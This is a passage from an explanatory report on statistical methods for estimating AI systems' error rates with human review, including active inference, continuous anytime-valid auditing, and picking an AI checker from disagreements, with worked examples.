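Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this kind of sampling with the model's own labels. They start with the model's label for every case and use human reviews to correct the total:

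estimated total = sum of the model's labels + sum over reviewed cases of (human label − model's label) / inclusion probability

Suppose a model labels 1,000 comments and calls 200 of them harmful. It is unsure about 100 comments and confident about 900, and people review a random 50 from each group. A comment's chance of being reviewed, called its inclusion probability, is 1/2 in the unsure group and 1/18 in the confident group.

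| Model's confidence | Harmful comments it missed | Harmless comments it called harmful | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 12 | 7 | (12 − 7) × 2 = +10 |
| Confident | 1 | 0 | 1 × 18 = +18 |

The corrected estimate is 228 harmful comments. On average over repeated samples, the method gives the right total no matter how bad the model is, because the corrections would add up to the model's whole error if people reviewed every comment. With a better model, the corrections are smaller and the estimate is more precise.

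An error rate counts both missed harmful comments and false alarms, but the two partly cancel out in the total number of harmful comments. These reviews imply about 56 wrong labels, (12 + 7) × 2 + 18, although the total changes by only 28.

Prediction-powered inference gives every case the same chance of review, so people correct the model's labels with an ordinary random sample. In active inference, the estimate is most precise when each case's chance of review is proportional to the typical size of the model's error, measured as the square root of its expected squared error. For yes/no labels, this is the square root of the chance that the model is wrong. A label with a 16% chance of being wrong should therefore be four times as likely to go to a reviewer as one with a 1% chance, not 16 times.

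A model can be confident and wrong, so Zrnic and Candès mix the uncertainty-based probabilities with a uniform probability. With 10,000 reviews for a million decisions, the uniform probability is 1%. An equal mixture gives every decision at least a 0.5% chance of review, so no reviewed error can count as more than 200 errors.

### How well active sampling works

In Zrnic and Candès's experiments, active inference needed up to about 80% fewer human labels than methods that didn't use a model. But part of that saving comes from using the model's labels and would also occur with uniform sampling.

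Active sampling, which favours uncertain cases, can give a less precise estimate than uniform sampling. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this when they estimated how many people approved of a US presidential candidate's messages, using a model that was trained on little data and had poor uncertainty scores. They fixed this by using early labels to check how reliable the scores were and moving the sampling probabilities towards uniform when the scores were unreliable. Across their tests, including one with GPT-4o's stated confidence, the adjusted method was essentially never worse than uniform or ordinary active sampling.

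In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran the original method on survey data from the same election. Uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than an equal mixture of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling, and the results were similar on three other datasets. In these tests, selecting uncertain cases gave no benefit beyond that of using the model's labels.

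The best way to set each case's chance of review from the model's uncertainty may depend on the data. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn a curve relating the two instead of assuming that the chance rises in proportion to the uncertainty. They used chest X-rays to compare how common enlarged hearts were in people above and below 40. Their estimates were as precise as those from a random sample with nearly three times as many human labels.

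An organisation that samples disagreements and agreements separately may gain little from a more complicated method that also uses models' predictions, because the grouping may already capture much of what those predictions would add. In Koomullil's data, predictions from a panel of models would have reduced the variance by a factor of seven in a simple random sample, but they narrowed the interval by only 3% once he had grouped the texts by the automated readers' votes.

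### Watching the error rate continuously

Many organisations review decisions every day and want to update their estimate as they go. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't designed for this. If a manager recalculates it every morning and stops reviewing when the result looks good, the risk of a misleading interval can be well above 5%, because each recalculation is another chance for one to appear.

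Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, published a method in November for continuous monitoring. It works as follows:

1. Send cases to people with the same probability until at least 30 have human labels.
2. Use those labels to predict, from several language models' outputs, what a person would say about each new case and how variable that answer is.
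3. Make the chance of review proportional to the predicted standard deviation, with a minimum for every case.
4. Draw at random whether a person reviews the case, and add any new label to the data.
5. Update the range of plausible values for the average human label.

To calculate the range, the researchers give every possible value of the average a score that starts at 1 and tends to grow when the labels contradict that value. They rule a value out when its score reaches 20. The true value's score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so people can check the range as often as they like and stop as soon as it is narrow enough.

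The researchers tested this on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. They estimated how often a DeepSeek model made the same choice as a person, which was about 62% of the time. Their method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range ten percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best alternative, a version of the method by Li and colleagues. For ranges of the same width, the new method needed 483 labels instead of 566 to estimate the political leaning of news articles, and 616 instead of 742 to estimate how many headlines contained misinformation.

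In a simulation, choosing cases by how much three AI judges disagreed was markedly worse than uniform sampling, probably because the feature that made some cases uncertain for people barely affected the judges' scores. In the running example, however, disagreements contain far more errors. An organisation should use its pilot to check whether its own disagreements do too before it builds a review plan around them.

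Gao and colleagues assume that people's labels are always correct and that the mix of cases stays the same. Their method therefore does not account for errors that reviewers miss. If a system became worse after nine good months, the long-run average would also change slowly, so the organisation would need to start a new estimate after any important change.

### Choosing an AI checker

Reviewing only disagreements can be enough if the aim is to choose between two systems rather than measure either one's error rate. A mistake that both systems make adds one error to each system's count, so it doesn't change the difference between them. In the running example, the disagreements alone show that the second system makes 20,000 more errors than the first (24,600 − 4,600).

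In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) use this fact to choose which AI model should check another model's answers. The choice can matter even when the candidates seem equally good. Two models each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly on their own, but when each revised a third model's answers, one finished with 813 correct and the other with 762.

The researchers then compared keeping the original answers with using one of three AI checkers on 700 questions. They asked how many correct answers a team would have to look up before it could be certain of its choice. The team could stop once no other option could beat its choice by more than seven correct answers, whatever the remaining answers were.

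| Order in which the team looks up answers | Average number needed |
|---|---|
| Random | 599 |
| Disagreements first, in random order | 250 |
| Answers most likely to settle the choice first | 223 |

All the options gave the same answer to between 351 and 433 of the 700 questions, depending on which model wrote the original answers, so looking up the correct answers to those questions couldn't change the ranking. The more elaborate order saved much less than putting disagreements first.

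A second test shows why this approach can't measure an error rate. Bui and Mai compared two ways of producing a figure for 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The methods disagreed on five reports, and recalculation showed that both were wrong on all five. This was enough to show that the methods were equally accurate, without checking the other 43 reports. But when the researchers checked those 43, they found that both methods had given the same wrong figure in 35, so each was right on only eight of the 48 reports. Checking three of the 43 at random would have had a 99.5% chance of revealing at least one of these shared errors.

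### Keeping the sample reliable

Reviewers should receive disagreements, agreements and planted errors in one unmarked queue, as in the British checks on benefit advances. Mixing may also keep them alert, because about 8% of the cases in an even split contain errors, compared with 1% in a simple random sample.

Hiding the second system's answer might lead a reviewer to miss a mistake. The organisation can therefore ask for a verdict first, then reveal the answer and let the reviewer revise the verdict. It should use the first verdict to estimate the error rate and can use the final one to decide the case. If it estimated error rates from final verdicts, reviewers would have had extra help only in disagreements, and the two groups' error rates would not be comparable.

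Selection also has to be unpredictable. If staff know that every hundredth decision goes to a reviewer, they can take more care with those decisions, and the measured error rate will be too low. Someone outside the team that runs the system should draw the sample with random numbers after the decisions are final, and record each decision's probability of being selected. Unpredictability matters most for decisions on which the two systems agree. Under the plan that mostly reviews disagreements, a fraudster who can fool both systems has only a 1 in 485 chance of facing a human review.

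When either model changes, the organisation needs to sort new decisions into groups again. Suppose an update raises the number of disagreements from 29,200 to 60,000 while people still review 5,000 of them. Each error found now stands for 12 errors instead of about six, so using the old weight would roughly halve that group's estimate. The error rates within the groups may have changed too, so the organisation also needs a new pilot. Bui and Mai point out that even a new prompt or setting changes what an audit has tested. Results from before and after an update should therefore go into separate estimates.
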